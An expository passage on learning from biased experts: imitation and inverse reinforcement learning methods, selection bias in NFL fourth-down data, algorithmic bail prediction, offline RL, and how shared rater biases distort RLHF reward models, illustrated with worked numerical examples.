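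ILEED works well when demonstrators' errors are random. In a simulated task with a maximum reward of 1, where nine of ten demonstrators acted almost entirely at random, behavioural cloning scored 0.18 and ILEED scored 0.91. In another test, each of three demonstrators was good at one of three tasks and nearly random at the other two. ILEED scored 0.70, while the best demonstrator scored 0.44.

The gains on human data were smaller. People of mixed ability steered a robot arm to place a nut on a rod, and policies trained on their demonstrations with ILEED succeeded 66.4% of the time on average, compared with 61.6% for the strongest cloning method. ILEED also ranked five groups of chess players in the correct order of strength using only their endgames.

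A bias shared by the whole profession defeats the method. With only two options, going for it and punting, the formula becomes

P(go) − ½ = ρ (π\*(go) − ½)

Expertise cannot be negative, so both sides must have the same sign. If every coach goes for it less than half the time, the fitted policy will too, whatever the estimated expertise levels.

The estimated expertise levels can be in the wrong order. Suppose, with invented numbers, that going for it is the right choice, and that timid coaches do it 10% of the time and bold coaches 40%. A policy of always punting fits these choices perfectly if the timid coaches have expertise 0.8 and the bold ones 0.2. Other policies also fit, but each requires the timid coaches to be four times as expert as the bold ones.

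A minority of bold coaches may not help even if they go for it more than half the time. If they do so 60% of the time, no single policy fits both groups exactly. With equal amounts of data from each group and this situation considered alone, the most likely fit still favours punting and models the bold coaches as equally likely to punt or go for it. The learner would need about 18 times as much data from bold coaches as from timid ones before the most likely fit favoured going for it.

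*Imitating the Imperfect* (Pan, Lu and colleagues, 2026) replaces the random component with a second, unknown policy. In its model, every demonstrator mixes the same good behaviour with the same bad behaviour, in different proportions. The learner trains a classifier to predict which demonstrator made each choice, then uses the predictions to score how likely each choice is to be good. It alternates between updating these scores and estimating the proportions, and finally uses the scores as a reward for reinforcement learning. In simulated control tasks, the method performed about as well as methods trained only on the good data, even when good behaviour made up 5% to 15% of each record.

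The method can therefore handle a mistake that most demonstrators make most of the time. In the example with coaches who go for it 10% and 40% of the time, the classifier would learn that attempts are more typical of the second group, but not whether attempts are good or bad behaviour. Pan and colleagues determine this by asking an expert about at least one case. If that expert is another coach who would rather punt, the labels will be reversed. And if all coaches went for it equally often, the classifier would have no differences to learn from.

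### Limiting how far each expert falls short

In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026), the designer specifies a limit εₖ on how far each demonstrator *k* falls short of the best policy, and the learner keeps every reward consistent with all the limits. This method requires no assumption about how experts err.

To state the constraint, let *d* be a policy's occupancy, the share of time it spends on each combination of state and action, with later steps counting for less. Multiplying each share by the reward *r* for that combination and adding up gives the policy's average reward, *r*·*d*. A reward is feasible if, for every demonstrator,

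(largest *r*·*d* that any policy can achieve) − *r*·*d*ₖ ≤ εₖ

Rewards must also be non-negative and add up to 1, since otherwise a learner could meet any limit by shrinking them all. The learner does not have to try every policy to find the largest value. It can look for a number *v*(s) for each state that satisfies

*v*(s) ≥ *r*(s, a) + γ × (average *v* of the next state)

for every action, where γ is the factor by which each later step counts for less. Any such *v* gives an upper bound on what a policy can earn, and the lowest bound is exact. All these conditions are linear, so a standard linear program can solve them.

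Kim and colleagues' theorems assume that no declared limit rules out a reward the designer is looking for. Each new demonstrator then adds a constraint, so the feasible set can shrink but never grow. It is certain to shrink if

ε(new) < α / N

where α is the share of the new demonstrator's time spent on state–action pairs that no earlier demonstrator used, and N is the number of pairs already used. A coach who tries something new can therefore make the set smaller without being a good coach, provided the declared limit is tight.

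Two further theorems bound the remaining error, which is the most that the truly optimal policy could lose under any feasible reward. In the first, the error is at most the distance between the optimal occupancy and some mixture of the demonstrators' occupancies, plus that mixture's average limit. This bound is of little use when nearly all coaches punt, because no mixture of their occupancies is close to the optimal one.

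The second theorem does not need any demonstrator to be close to optimal. It counts a reward as wrong if the optimal policy under that reward would lose more than δ. For each wrong reward, there must be a demonstrator who, under a correct reward, falls short of optimal by an amount within δ of the declared limit. Switching from that correct reward to the wrong one must also help the optimal policy more than it helps the demonstrator. The demonstrator would then exceed the limit, which rules out the wrong reward. If every wrong reward can be ruled out this way, the error is at most δ. The designer therefore needs limits that are nearly exact as well as safe.

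Kim and colleagues tested the method on a 20-by-20 grid with 20 portals that worked as shortcuts. In the harder version, each demonstrator knew only one portal. Under the inferred reward, the optimal policy fell short by 0.389 with one demonstrator and by 0.043 with 20. For maximum-entropy IRL, which assumes that people maximise reward plus a bonus for randomness, the shortfall fell only from 0.564 to 0.550.

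A second test used a small language model trained to score answers to arithmetic problems. Each of five demonstrators could use only one of five tools. With all five demonstrators, the model scored a fully correct answer above one with a single wrong tool 75% of the time. The maximum-entropy version averaged 32%, worse than guessing.

These results matter for shared bias because, at any given portal, 19 of the 20 demonstrators made the same mistake. A majority vote would have copied that mistake. The feasible-set method needed only one demonstrator to be right at each portal, not necessarily the same one each time, and a valid limit for every demonstrator.

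In the fourth-down example, a career-minded coach goes for it 27% of the time, although doing so is better by 3 percentage points of win probability. The coach therefore gives up an average of 0.73 × 3, or about 2.2, percentage points. The values that remain feasible for the advantage of going for it depend heavily on the limit, as the table shows.

| Declared limit (points) | Feasible advantage of going for it (points) |
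|---|---|
| 5 | −18.5 to +6.8 |
| 2.2 (the true shortfall) | −8.1 to +3.0 |
| 1 | −3.7 to +1.4 |
| 0 | 0 |

A limit that is too high leaves the learner less certain, but one that is too low excludes the true answer of 3. The designer could not detect this mistake from the data, because a reward that values both options equally satisfies every limit, so the feasible set never becomes empty unless the designer adds other constraints. Kim and colleagues did not test limits that were too low. They suggest starting with loose limits when the right ones are unknown, then tightening them while monitoring validation performance. If validation measured agreement with the coaches' own choices, it would encourage the designer to tighten the limits too far.

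Adding more coaches with the same habits and the same limit would not change the range. Adding one who goes for it 82% of the time, with the correct limit of 0.54 points, would narrow the range to between −0.7 and +3.0.

The learner must still pick one reward from the range. Kim and colleagues choose the one that gives demonstrators the largest average lead over a baseline policy known to be worse, and suggest a random policy if no better baseline is available. The career-minded coach punts more often than a random policy would, so with that baseline and only this coach's data, the rule selects −8.1. This implies that punting is far better, even though the declared limit was correct. With a baseline that always punts, the rule selects +3.0, the correct value, but a designer who chose that baseline would already have to believe that going for it is better.

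### Choosing where to watch the expert

Different rewards that fit a coach's choices at one success rate may predict different choices at another, as the earlier example of two penalties showed. A designer who could watch a coach at both success rates could tell the rewards apart.

*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) lets the learner choose these conditions. The method assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features and is the same in every environment, and that the expert follows the maximum-entropy model with a known amount of randomness.

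The learner first watches the expert in each available environment to get a rough estimate of the reward. It then works out how much the expert's behaviour in each environment would change with the parts of the reward that are still uncertain. It watches the expert in the environment where behaviour would change most, updates its estimate and repeats. After the first phase, the upper bound on the error falls roughly in inverse proportion to the number of demonstrations, however many environments are available.

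In a test with 100 random mazes, the learner did best when it skipped the first phase. It then did as well with 20 demonstrations as a learner that cycled through the mazes did with 100 demonstrations. It often chose mazes where the expert could not reach any goal. The expert wandered at random there, which showed that all the reachable squares were worth the same.

Villin and colleagues also consider an expert who pursues a slightly different reward from the one the designer wants. The loss from using the learned reward in environment *P* is then at most a constant times

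*g*(*P*) β² + ε(mis)

Here β² measures how uncertain the estimated reward still is, and *g*(*P*) measures how strongly good performance in *P* depends on the uncertain parts. Their product shrinks as demonstrations accumulate. The last term is the expert's largest loss in any available environment, measured by the true reward, and Villin and colleagues write that "No amount of demonstrations removes this bias."

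A career-minded coach fits this description because the coach pursues T + λC instead of T. But the guarantee holds only when the two objectives differ slightly. With one feature per action and the randomness from the fourth-down example, it allows a career motive worth up to about 1.4 points of win probability, and the motive in the example is worth 5.

For larger differences, the method may still estimate the coach's objective accurately, but that objective includes the career motive. Watching the coach's choices at several success rates could show that the coach dislikes failure more than its effect on winning justifies. A designer who was sure that only winning mattered could then remove the extra penalty on failure, but that designer already knew the goal and had little need to infer it from the coach.

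### Comparing choices under different career pressure

A designer could instead vary the career stakes while keeping the game situation the same. This should change the career motive but not the task advantage, so the learner can estimate what the coach would do without career pressure.

As an illustration, suppose that going for it is better for the task by 2.3 percentage points of win probability, and that its career cost to the coach is 3 times the level of pressure. The net value of going for it, as the coach sees it, is then

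- at pressure 0.5: 2.3 − 1.5 = 0.8
- at pressure 1: 2.3 − 3 = −0.7

With the Boltzmann-rational rule from the earlier examples (β = 50), coaches would go for it 60% of the time at the lower pressure and 41% at the higher. The learner infers the two net values from these rates. Half a unit of pressure lowers the value by 1.5, so removing the remaining half unit would raise it from 0.8 to 2.3, which is the true task advantage. At zero pressure, coaches would go for it 76% of the time.

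The calculation works even if every coach has the same career motive, because it depends on differences in pressure, not character. Its most fragile assumption, among several, is that the designer knows what zero pressure is. Suppose the true pressures are 0.75 and 1.25, but the designer still records them as 0.5 and 1. The net values are now 0.05 and −1.45. The difference is still 1.5, so the same procedure returns 0.05 + 1.5 = 1.55. This estimate of the task advantage is 0.75 points too low, because the records miss 0.25 units of pressure and each unit lowers the net value by 3. An error in the scale would not bias the estimate. If every true pressure were twice the recorded one, the line would be steeper but would still reach the task advantage at zero.

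The career penalty must also rise linearly with pressure. If it were 3 times the square of the pressure, the procedure would return 3.8. Data from a third level of pressure would show that the relationship isn't linear. The chance of dismissal is therefore a poor measure of pressure, because the pressure to conform does not rise steadily with it.

The task advantage must not change with pressure, a condition economists call an exclusion restriction. If coaches under high pressure have weaker teams, for whom going for it is worth only 1.8 points, the procedure returns 2.8. The same doubt about team quality applied to Owens and Roach's comparison, and following one coach over time would again reduce it.

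The procedure removes only the part of the bias that responds to incentives, so it doesn't correct mistaken beliefs. If all coaches underestimate the advantage by 1 point whatever the pressure, it still returns 1.3. Learning the bias from cases where the goals are known could in principle correct both the mistaken beliefs and the effect of incentives.

Extrapolation also magnifies sampling error. If the two net values are equally precise, the standard error of the result is 2.2 times that of each value when the pressures are 0.5 and 1, and more than 13 times when they are 0.9 and 1. A designer therefore needs some coaches who are under very little pressure.

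Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, prove a related result about cognitive bias. They consider a person who repeatedly chooses among options and learns from the results, while an observer sees only the choices. In one version, the person has a fixed bias, so that a success registers as a success with probability *u* and a failure registers as one with probability *v*. An option that works at rate μ then seems to work at rate

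*u*μ + *v*(1 − μ)

For example, if *u* is 0.8 and *v* is 0, an option that works 60% of the time seems to the person to work 48% of the time. The person then makes the same choices as an unbiased person whose option does work 48% of the time. A learner can't tell the two people apart, however many choices it observes, and it has the same problem with a coach who punts.

Biechy and colleagues then let the observer intervene by making the chosen option fail many times in a row. An unbiased person gives up on the option, but someone with confirmation bias keeps choosing it because they discount failures that contradict a strong belief. If the person is confident enough at the start, the observer can identify the bias with any desired accuracy using a finite number of forced failures.

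Forcing failures may not reveal a fixed bias. When *v* is 0, both people register every failure correctly, so their responses don't show the bias. Biechy and colleagues' test works on confirmation bias because that bias depends on beliefs, which forced failures challenge. A career motive depends on who judges the decision, so a designer would learn more by changing the judges than by changing the odds of failure.

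A team's owner could remove the career pressure by promising a coach that fourth-down decisions will not affect the next contract, and the designer could then record the pressure as zero. This works only if the coach believes the promise. If a quarter of a unit of pressure remained in the example, the coach would act as though going for it were worth 1.55 points, and the designer would mistake that for the true advantage.

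## Learning from outcomes instead of choices

If a designer cannot separate a coach's motives, the learner can score actions by their recorded results instead of treating the coach's choices as evidence of what is good. On fourth down, the learner would compare how often teams won after going for it with how often they won after punting in the same situation. The coach's reason for choosing would then matter only if it was also connected to the result.

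### Scoring actions by their results

Offline reinforcement learning is reinforcement learning from a fixed set of records, without new trials. Many of its methods build on Q-learning, which estimates the value of taking action *a* in situation *s* as

Q(s, a) = average of [r + max Q(s′, b)]

over all recorded cases of that action in that situation. Here *r* is the reward before the team's next decision, s′ is the situation at that decision, and the maximum is over the actions *b* available there. The learner repeats the calculation until the values settle, much as Romer did for field positions. But Romer valued each position by how teams actually played from there, while Q-learning assumes the best choice at every later step.

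A learner needs much less data if it judges a choice by the value of the next situation instead of by who wins the game. In the invented fourth-down example, going for it wins 53% of games and punting wins 50%, and career-minded coaches go for it about 270 times in 1,000. If the learner compares the shares of games won, its estimate of the 3-point advantage has a standard error of 3.6 points, so it could easily get the sign wrong. But if data from other plays have already established that a team has a 62% chance of winning after a success and 44% after a failure, the learner has to estimate only how often attempts succeed, and the standard error falls to about half a point.

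If the career motive is three times as strong, attempts fall to two or three in 1,000, and the standard error rises to nearly 6 points even with the better method.

Small samples are especially likely to mislead a learner that looks for the highest value. If attempts succeed half the time, one in eight samples of three attempts contains only successes. A learner that examined 40 kinds of fourth down, with three attempts at each, would find about five perfect records and overvalue all five. Because the formula takes a maximum, these overestimates then raise the estimated values of earlier situations.

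### Ranking whole demonstrations

Ranking methods use less detailed information about results. In 2019 Brown, Goo and colleagues introduced T-REX, which needs only a ranking of demonstrations from worse to better. It trains a reward model by using the Bradley–Terry formula to compare the total predicted rewards of two demonstrations, much as preference learning compares two answers. Reinforcement learning then trains a policy to maximize this reward. If better players of a video game get farther through a level, the model can learn that progress is good, and the new policy may get farther than any of the players. In tests on Atari games and simulated robots, T-REX often outscored the best demonstration.

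Ranking football games by who won could teach the wrong lesson, because losing teams have more reason to gamble. Adams found that coaches in the 1998 to 2000 seasons were more likely to go for it when they were behind, when little time remained and when they were underdogs. Suppose, with invented numbers, that going for it always adds 2 percentage points to the chance of winning:

| | Fourth downs | Share on which teams go for it | Wins after a punt | Wins after going for it |
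|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team is ahead | 100 | 10% | 80% | 82% |
| Team is behind | 100 | 40% | 20% | 22% |
| Both together | 200 | 25% | 56% | 34% |

A learner that ignored the score would estimate that going for it makes a team 22 points worse off. Including the score fixes the error in this example, but not in cases where the records omit whatever made the coach go for it.

D-REX, which Brown and colleagues introduced in 2020, produces its own rankings. It clones the demonstrator, replaces a growing share of the clone's actions with random ones, and assumes that each noisier version is worse. This is sensible when the demonstrator does much better than chance, but coaches did not on the fourth downs where Romer's estimates favoured going for it. They went for it on only 10% of those plays. A clone that chose at random between going for it and kicking on half of them would go for it 30%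 of the time. D-REX would rank this noisier clone lower, and could therefore learn to penalise the attempts that Romer's estimates favoured.

Later methods use other kinds of information. *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings* (2025) combines rankings of demonstrations with pairwise preferences. The 2026 method of Pan and colleagues requires at least one label instead of a ranking. Whoever supplies the rankings or labels can reintroduce the bias. For example, football executives who ranked coaches by reputation might put the conventional ones first.

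A learner can also start by imitating and then use a reward signal to improve. *Going Beyond Expert Performance via Deep Implicit Imitation Reinforcement Learning* does this with records that show the situations an expert passed through but not the expert's actions. The learner explores the environment to work out which actions would produce the same changes. It keeps comparing its own performance with the expert's guidance and relies on its own experience when that guidance is no better. In tests it earned up to 130% more reward than a standard deep Q-network, which learns without an expert. This approach isn't limited to the expert's level of performance, but the learner must be able to practise and see its reward, and it can't play thousands of practice games in a football league.

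### The attempts coaches chose to make

The few attempts in the records may also differ from the situations in which coaches chose not to try, as Lopez found using exact distances for "fourth and 1". Brill and colleagues point out that public records omit the play a coach had in mind. A team with an unusually good short-yardage play will try more often and succeed more often, and a learner without data on the play will predict the same success rate for other teams.

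Daly-Grafstein, in *Correcting for preferential bias in NFL fourth-down decision making*, treats this as a missing-data problem. Every fourth down has some chance of success, but the result is missing whenever the team kicked. The correction uses a generalised version of the Heckman selection model, which estimates the decision and the result together. In its basic form,

the coach goes for it if A + *u* > 0

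the attempt would succeed if B + *e* > 0

A and B depend on recorded facts such as the distance to gain. The terms *u* and *e* stand for everything the records omit, and the model estimates the correlation ρ between them. If ρ is positive, the unrecorded facts that encourage a coach to try also make success more likely.

For example, suppose coaches go for it on 30% of a certain kind of fourth down, and attempts would succeed 55% of the time if every team tried. If ρ is 0.3 and both hidden terms follow a normal distribution, the attempts coaches make succeed about 69% of the time, and the ones they decline would have succeeded about 49% of the time. A learner that applied the observed 69% to every team would overestimate the success rate for the teams that kicked by about 20 points.

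Daly-Grafstein fitted the model to all fourth downs from the 2014 to 2021 NFL seasons. The correlation was positive when teams had several reasonable options, because better teams chose to go for it more often. It was negative when the game situation forced teams to try, because weaker teams are in that position more often. Success rates based only on actual attempts are therefore too high when the distance is short and too low when it is long.

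Correcting the data makes the recommended policy more cautious at short distances and bolder at long ones. Overall, Sandholtz and colleagues warn that uncorrected data can produce overly aggressive policies. They add that the model estimates each coach's tendency to go for it, separately from the situation and the team's ability. These estimates would help a designer find coaches who differ from the norm, though they would not explain the difference.

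An earlier correction by Adams gives an idea of how far the policy might move. It used a single correlation for all 11,358 fourth downs, including 1,332 attempts, and estimated it at −0.04 with a standard error of 0.06, which is indistinguishable from zero. Daly-Grafstein's results suggest that positive correlations in some situations may have cancelled out negative ones in others.

In Romer's third-down data, the success rate falls by about 5 percentage points for each extra yard needed between one and five yards, and by about 2 points between five and ten. Adams's corrected rates were at most about 2 points lower than Romer's, which would change only decisions near the longest distance worth attempting. That limit would shrink by less than half a yard in a team's own half, where Romer put it at about four yards, and by about one yard at the opponent's 33-yard line, where he put it at almost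 ten.

These corrections depend on assumptions that are hard to check. The model can separate the decision from the result most convincingly when some variable affects the coach's choice but not the chance of success. Adams relied partly on the score and the clock, which affect the choice, but a defence protecting a lead may also play differently, so the score may affect success too. Without such a variable, the answer depends on the assumed distribution of the unobserved terms.

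Comparing raw success rates is also inconclusive. Wharton researchers found that 42.7% of fourth-and-5 plays and 43.4% of third-and-5 plays succeeded, but warned that selection could distort such figures. The two rates could be similar because both are accurate or because different errors happen to offset each other.

### Bail: results only for the people released

Bail decisions create a more extreme version of the same gap. After an arrest, a judge decides whether the defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. The court later learns whether a released defendant came back for trial, but nobody finds out what a jailed defendant would have done if released.

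Career pressure may affect these decisions too. The public may blame a judge who releases someone who then commits a violent crime, but nobody can see the mistake when a judge jails a harmless person. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright (2024) studied a natural experiment in which judges received an algorithm's recommendations in only some cases. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 50% in marginal cases. Albright considers this consistent with reputational cover, since a judge can point to the recommendation if the defendant reoffends.

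Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, trained an algorithm on outcomes instead of judges' choices. Their data covered 758,027 people arrested in New York City between 2008 and 2013. The algorithm predicted each defendant's risk of failing to appear in court from their past record, the current charge and other facts available to the judge. Under New York law, judges should consider only this risk in bail hearings. In the New York results below, "crime" means failing to appear unless another offence is named. Kleinberg and colleagues tested the algorithm on cases left out of training.

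Judges released 48.5% of the defendants whom the algorithm placed in the riskiest 1%. Of those released, 56.3% failed to appear and 62.7% committed new crimes, so the judges were not releasing only the safe members of this group. But they might have known the risk and accepted it because they thought jail should be rare.

To test that explanation, Kleinberg and colleagues compared lenient judges with strict ones. Cases go mostly to whichever judge is working that day, so the different judges see similar defendants. If they all ranked defendants correctly by risk, a stricter judge would jail everyone a lenient one would, plus the riskiest of those the lenient judge would release. This comparison avoids the problem of missing outcomes because the additional people to jail are chosen from those whom lenient judges released, whose behaviour is on record.

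Stricter judges did not choose the riskiest defendants for their additional detentions. The second most lenient fifth of judges could have made all their additional detentions from the riskiest 12.0% of defendants, but only 33.2% came from that group. The table compares all the stricter judges with the most lenient fifth.

| Whom the stricter judges jail in addition | Increase in jailing rate | Reduction in crime |
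|---|---|---|
| The people they actually chose | 13.0 points | 18.7% |
| The riskiest first, for the same reduction in crime | 6.3 points | 18.7% |
| The riskiest first, for the same increase in jailing | 13.0 points | 32.9% |

These results would be misleading if the most lenient judges were unusually good at spotting dangerous people, but Kleinberg and colleagues present evidence against that.

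A complete change of policy would also release some people whom judges had jailed, so evaluating it requires estimating what those people would have done if released. Kleinberg and colleagues based these estimates on the outcomes of released defendants with similar records. They used separate data for this step so that the algorithm would not be tested on outcomes it had helped to estimate. They estimated that releasing people in order of predicted risk, lowest first, could reduce crime by about 25% without jailing more people, or reduce the number of people jailed by about 42% without increasing crime.

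Both figures depend on the assumption that jailed and released defendants with the same record carry the same risk. A judge may have noticed something in the courtroom that isn't in the record, so the jailed defendants could be more dangerous than they appear. Kleinberg and colleagues repeated the calculation with fairly extreme assumptions about these differences and still found gains.

Judges may also pursue goals besides getting defendants to return to court. If they were trying to limit racial disparities, an algorithm could appear better only because it did not account for that goal. The researchers found that a suitable version of the new policy could reduce crime, the jail population and racial disparities together. Judges might instead care most about violence, but the algorithm trained only on failures to appear also reduced every other type of crime, including violent crime. An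 algorithm trained to predict violence could cut murders, rapes and robberies by 57.3% without jailing more people. Results were similar overall in a broader dataset of 151,461 felony defendants from 40 large urban counties.

Such checks work only for goals recorded in the data. If a judge released a high-risk defendant who was the only carer for a young child, and the data did not mention the child, the release would look like a mistake. The main comparisons also keep either the jailing rate or the crime rate fixed, so they can show that judges jail the wrong people, but not that fear of blame makes all of them jail too many.

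Kleinberg and colleagues also trained a model to predict the judges' decisions and released defendants in the order it suggested. The model did much better than the judges. The judges' departures from their usual pattern were apparently mostly noise, so removing them helped, as it does when experts make independent errors. Removing noise would not fix the fourth-down decisions Romer studied, because the coaches' usual choices were themselves mistaken.

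Judges' records also cover both choices much better than coaches' records do. Judges released nearly half of even the riskiest group of defendants, while the coaches Romer studied almost never went for it on fourth down in their own half. Coaches are also harder to compare than judges because teams don't get their coaches at random. Even in bail, comparing judges can't show how defendants would behave on release if even the most lenient judges would jail them.

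The missing results also make it hard to judge an algorithm once people are using it. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, developed methods to test whether people who override an algorithm add useful private information or bring back their own mistakes. Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2020), in *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms*, dealt with the same missing results when measuring whether an algorithm discriminates.

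### Caution, simulation and experiment

A designer with only a fixed set of records can make the learner pessimistic, so that it lowers its estimate of an action's value when there is little evidence. Conservative Q-learning does this by penalising high values for actions that are rare in the data, while implicit Q-learning avoids evaluating actions the records do not contain. This protects the learner from estimates that are too high by chance.

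Pessimism also favours whatever the experts usually did. Suppose the learner subtracts one standard error from the value of going for it. With two or three attempts in the fourth-down example, this lowers the estimate from 53% to about 47%, and the learner punts. The penalty falls below the true 3-point advantage only after nine attempts, and coaches who go for it once in 400 times would need about 3,600 such fourth downs to reach nine. The designer may accept this where an untested action could kill a patient, but in football it would mostly preserve the custom of punting.

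A simulator can supply the attempts that experts never made, provided its designer understands the task well enough to simulate it. Adams used a video game, but he could not tell what data determined its results. The game's computer coach, like real coaches, rarely went for it on fourth down, so he had to call the plays himself. The computer's defence used its special short-yardage formation only when the offence needed inches. When Adams made it use that formation with a full yard to go, attempts succeeded less often. A policy trained against the original defence would have learned to exploit a weakness that real opponents may not have.

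When mistakes do little harm, small deliberate experiments provide the most direct evidence. A team could toss a coin to decide whether to go for it on fourth downs where the options seem almost equally good, so the coach couldn't go for it only when success looked likely. Brill and colleagues estimated that the best choice raised the chance of winning by less than one percentage point on 44% of fourth downs from 2018 to 2022. By those estimates, a team would lose at most about a third of a win over 36 attempts on such plays. If the stakes resembled those in the fourth-down example, the team could use 36 attempts to estimate the value of going for it with a standard error of 1.5 points.

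The experiment would reveal less about plays that coaches consider reckless, unless success rates carry over from one part of the field to another. The coach would also need protection, because losing a game after a coin toss would be very hard to defend. Courts have less freedom to experiment, since they cannot reasonably jail people at random, but they can learn from the existing near-random assignment of judges.

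### Opponents and delayed results

Even accurate estimates from old records can become wrong once a team acts on them. Yam, who studied fourth downs with Lopez, told Inside Science that the benefit of going for it might shrink if defences adapted to more frequent attempts. The invented success rates below show how following a learner's advice could make that advice outdated.

| | Defence expects a run | Defence expects a pass |
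|---|---|---|
| Offence runs | 50% | 80% |
| Offence passes | 70% | 40% |

Suppose defences in the records expected a run half the time, and runs succeeded 65% of the time and passes 55%. The learner would recommend running every time. Once opponents noticed, they would always expect a run, and the success rate would fall to 50%. A team that chose between running and passing at random with equal probability would succeed 60% of the time whatever the defence expected.

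Adaptation by opponents does not necessarily make the new policy a mistake. If an attempt needs only a 39% chance of success to be worthwhile, it is still worthwhile after adaptation lowers its chance to 50%. NFL success rates show no clear sign of adaptation so far, although better short-yardage plays may have hidden some. A designer should therefore keep measuring results after deployment and give more weight to recent ones if opponents are changing.

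Unlike a football game, many expert tasks lack a result that arrives quickly and that everyone accepts. A doctor may have to wait years to learn whether a treatment was right, and a school's teachers may disagree about whether exam results measure good teaching. Designers then tend to use whatever results an organisation already records, and organisations often record the things they blame people for. A hospital may have a complete list of complaints and lawsuits but no list of patients who had unnecessary tests. A learner trained to reduce complaints could order unnecessary tests to avoid them, as a cautious doctor does, even though it never copied a doctor's choices.

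## Preference labels from people with jobs to protect

When a task has no result that everyone accepts, designers often rely on preference learning, in which people compare answers. Most of these people are paid raters, but designers turn to doctors, lawyers and other professionals when a question needs expertise. Either kind of rater may have a job or a reputation to protect, so a label may reflect which answer is easier to defend instead of which is better.

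### How requesters pay and check raters

*The Data-Production Dispositif* (2022) uses 55 interviews and 210 instruction documents to describe the conditions of data workers in Venezuela and Argentina. Some instructions threatened workers with bans or non-payment, and some prompted them to think about what the client wanted. One task was a preference comparison, in which workers judged which of two lists of search suggestions was better. *The Consensus Trap* (Munir, Mah and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 346 papers and found the same pattern across the Global South, where the threat of non-payment leads workers to guess what the requester wants. The threat is credible, since *Whose Ground Truth?* (2021) cites research in which 94% of crowdworkers had done work that was rejected or unpaid.

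Requesters seldom know the right label, so they often compare each worker with the majority. *DynaSent* (2020), a collection of texts labelled by sentiment, dropped workers who disagreed with the majority more than 80% of the time. *Brexit Means Brexit* (2026), a study of Reddit posts, discarded the work of anyone who matched the majority of the other seven annotators less than 25% of the time. It later accepted only workers who matched it at least half the time. The study had good reason to screen workers, because several prolific ones were labelling posts without reading them. But *DynaSent* acknowledges that its workers' reasons for disagreeing are unknown, and that removing them may have added bias.

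Companies check preference data in similar ways. For *BeaverTails* (2023), a set of safety comparisons, a contractor inspected the labels against a written guideline, and the researchers then checked a sample of at least 10%. *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reports that OpenAI selected annotators who agreed with each other, and that their agreement rate was 76%, compared with 63% for Anthropic's annotators.

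Raters therefore have a reason to give the expected answer, but these studies did not measure how often that reason changes their labels. A rater who follows a guideline may simply be doing the job well. There is even less evidence about professionals. A doctor who compares two answers about a mild symptom might prefer the one that recommends an appointment, because no colleague would criticise that advice. No published study appears to have tested this by changing what is at stake for the doctor.

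### A bonus that every rater adds

Suppose answer A is direct and answer B is cautious, and A is better by 1 unit of true quality *r*. Let *d* be 1 for an answer that is easy to defend and 0 otherwise, and suppose every rater adds the same bonus *b* to defensible answers. The probability that a rater prefers A is then

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[r(A) − r(B) + b(d(A) − d(B))]))

This is the Bradley–Terry model with a different reward,

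R(y) = r(y) + b d(y)

A reward model trained on these labels learns R, up to a constant that doesn't affect comparisons. It fits the labels as well as a model trained on unbiased raters' labels would fit those, so the designer can't detect the bias from the fit. In the example, the learned advantage of the direct answer is 1 − *b*.

| Bonus for the cautious answer | Raters who choose the direct answer | Learned advantage of the direct answer | Chance that two raters agree |
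|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73% | +1 | 61% |
| 1 | 50% | 0 | 50% |
| 2 | 27% | −1 | 61% |
| 3 | 12% | −2 | 79% |

With a bonus of 2, the reward model ranks the worse answer higher, the same reversal that a career motive causes in inverse reinforcement learning. Collecting more comparisons only narrows the confidence interval around the wrong value. The 95% interval for the learned advantage runs from −1.44 to −0.56 with 100 comparisons, and from −1.04 to −0.96 with 10,000. Replacing each label with the majority vote of five raters increases the error, moving the estimate to about −1.95.

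Bonuses do less damage when they differ between raters. If half the raters gave a bonus of 2 to the cautious answer and half gave a bonus of 2 to the direct answer, 61% would choose the direct answer, and the reward model would still rank it higher.

Agreement between raters is a poor way to detect a shared bonus. Two raters agree 61% of the time with a bonus of either 0 or 2. A bonus of 3 raises their agreement to 79% but makes their labels less accurate.

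Removing dissenters can also strengthen the bias. Suppose 80% of raters add a bonus of 2 to the cautious answer, the rest add none, and the majority label is always the cautious answer. If a requester admits only raters who match the majority on at least half of 20 such comparisons, about 99% of the career-minded raters and 2% of the others remain. The learned advantage of the direct answer falls from −0.57 to −0.99. Raters who know about the rule also have a new reason to choose the cautious answer.

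In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) make a related argument about stress. If the same working conditions change what many raters prefer, the effect can remain after averaging, and checks based on agreement will not remove it. They propose a way to test this hypothesis but present no data.

Training a language model on the learned reward can exaggerate the bias further. Developers usually reward the model for high-scoring answers and penalise it for moving away from its starting behaviour. If κ is the strength of that penalty, the best policy satisfies

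odds of B over A = starting odds × exp([R(B) − R(A)] / κ)

With a bonus of 2 and κ = 0.5, a model that initially gave the two answers equally often learns to give the cautious one 88% of the time, although raters chose it only 73% of the time. Without the bonus, it would give the direct answer 88% of the time.

### What the votes leave open

A designer could try to estimate the bonus and subtract it. *BA-DPO* (Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi, 2026) does this by giving each rater a separate bias parameter for an attribute the designer names in advance. It adds these parameters to direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model.

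Votes can reveal how raters' biases differ but not their average. If the designer's model raises the quality of every defensible answer by *c* and lowers the bonus each rater gives such answers by *c*, its predicted votes stay the same. For example, three raters with bonuses of 1.5, 2 and 2.5 vote exactly like raters with bonuses of −0.5, 0 and 0.5 who face defensible answers that really are 2 units better. Votes reveal even the differences only if shared comparisons link the raters, directly or through other raters, and the two answers in those comparisons differ in defensibility.

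To test the method, Ferrara and colleagues added signatures to model answers and simulated 60 raters who favoured names typical of women. The raters' average bias was about 1 unit, so when two answers were equally good, they chose the one with the favoured signature roughly seven times in ten. Ordinary DPO raised a small language model's use of such names from 50% to 96%, while DPO with one shared bias parameter raised it to 55%.

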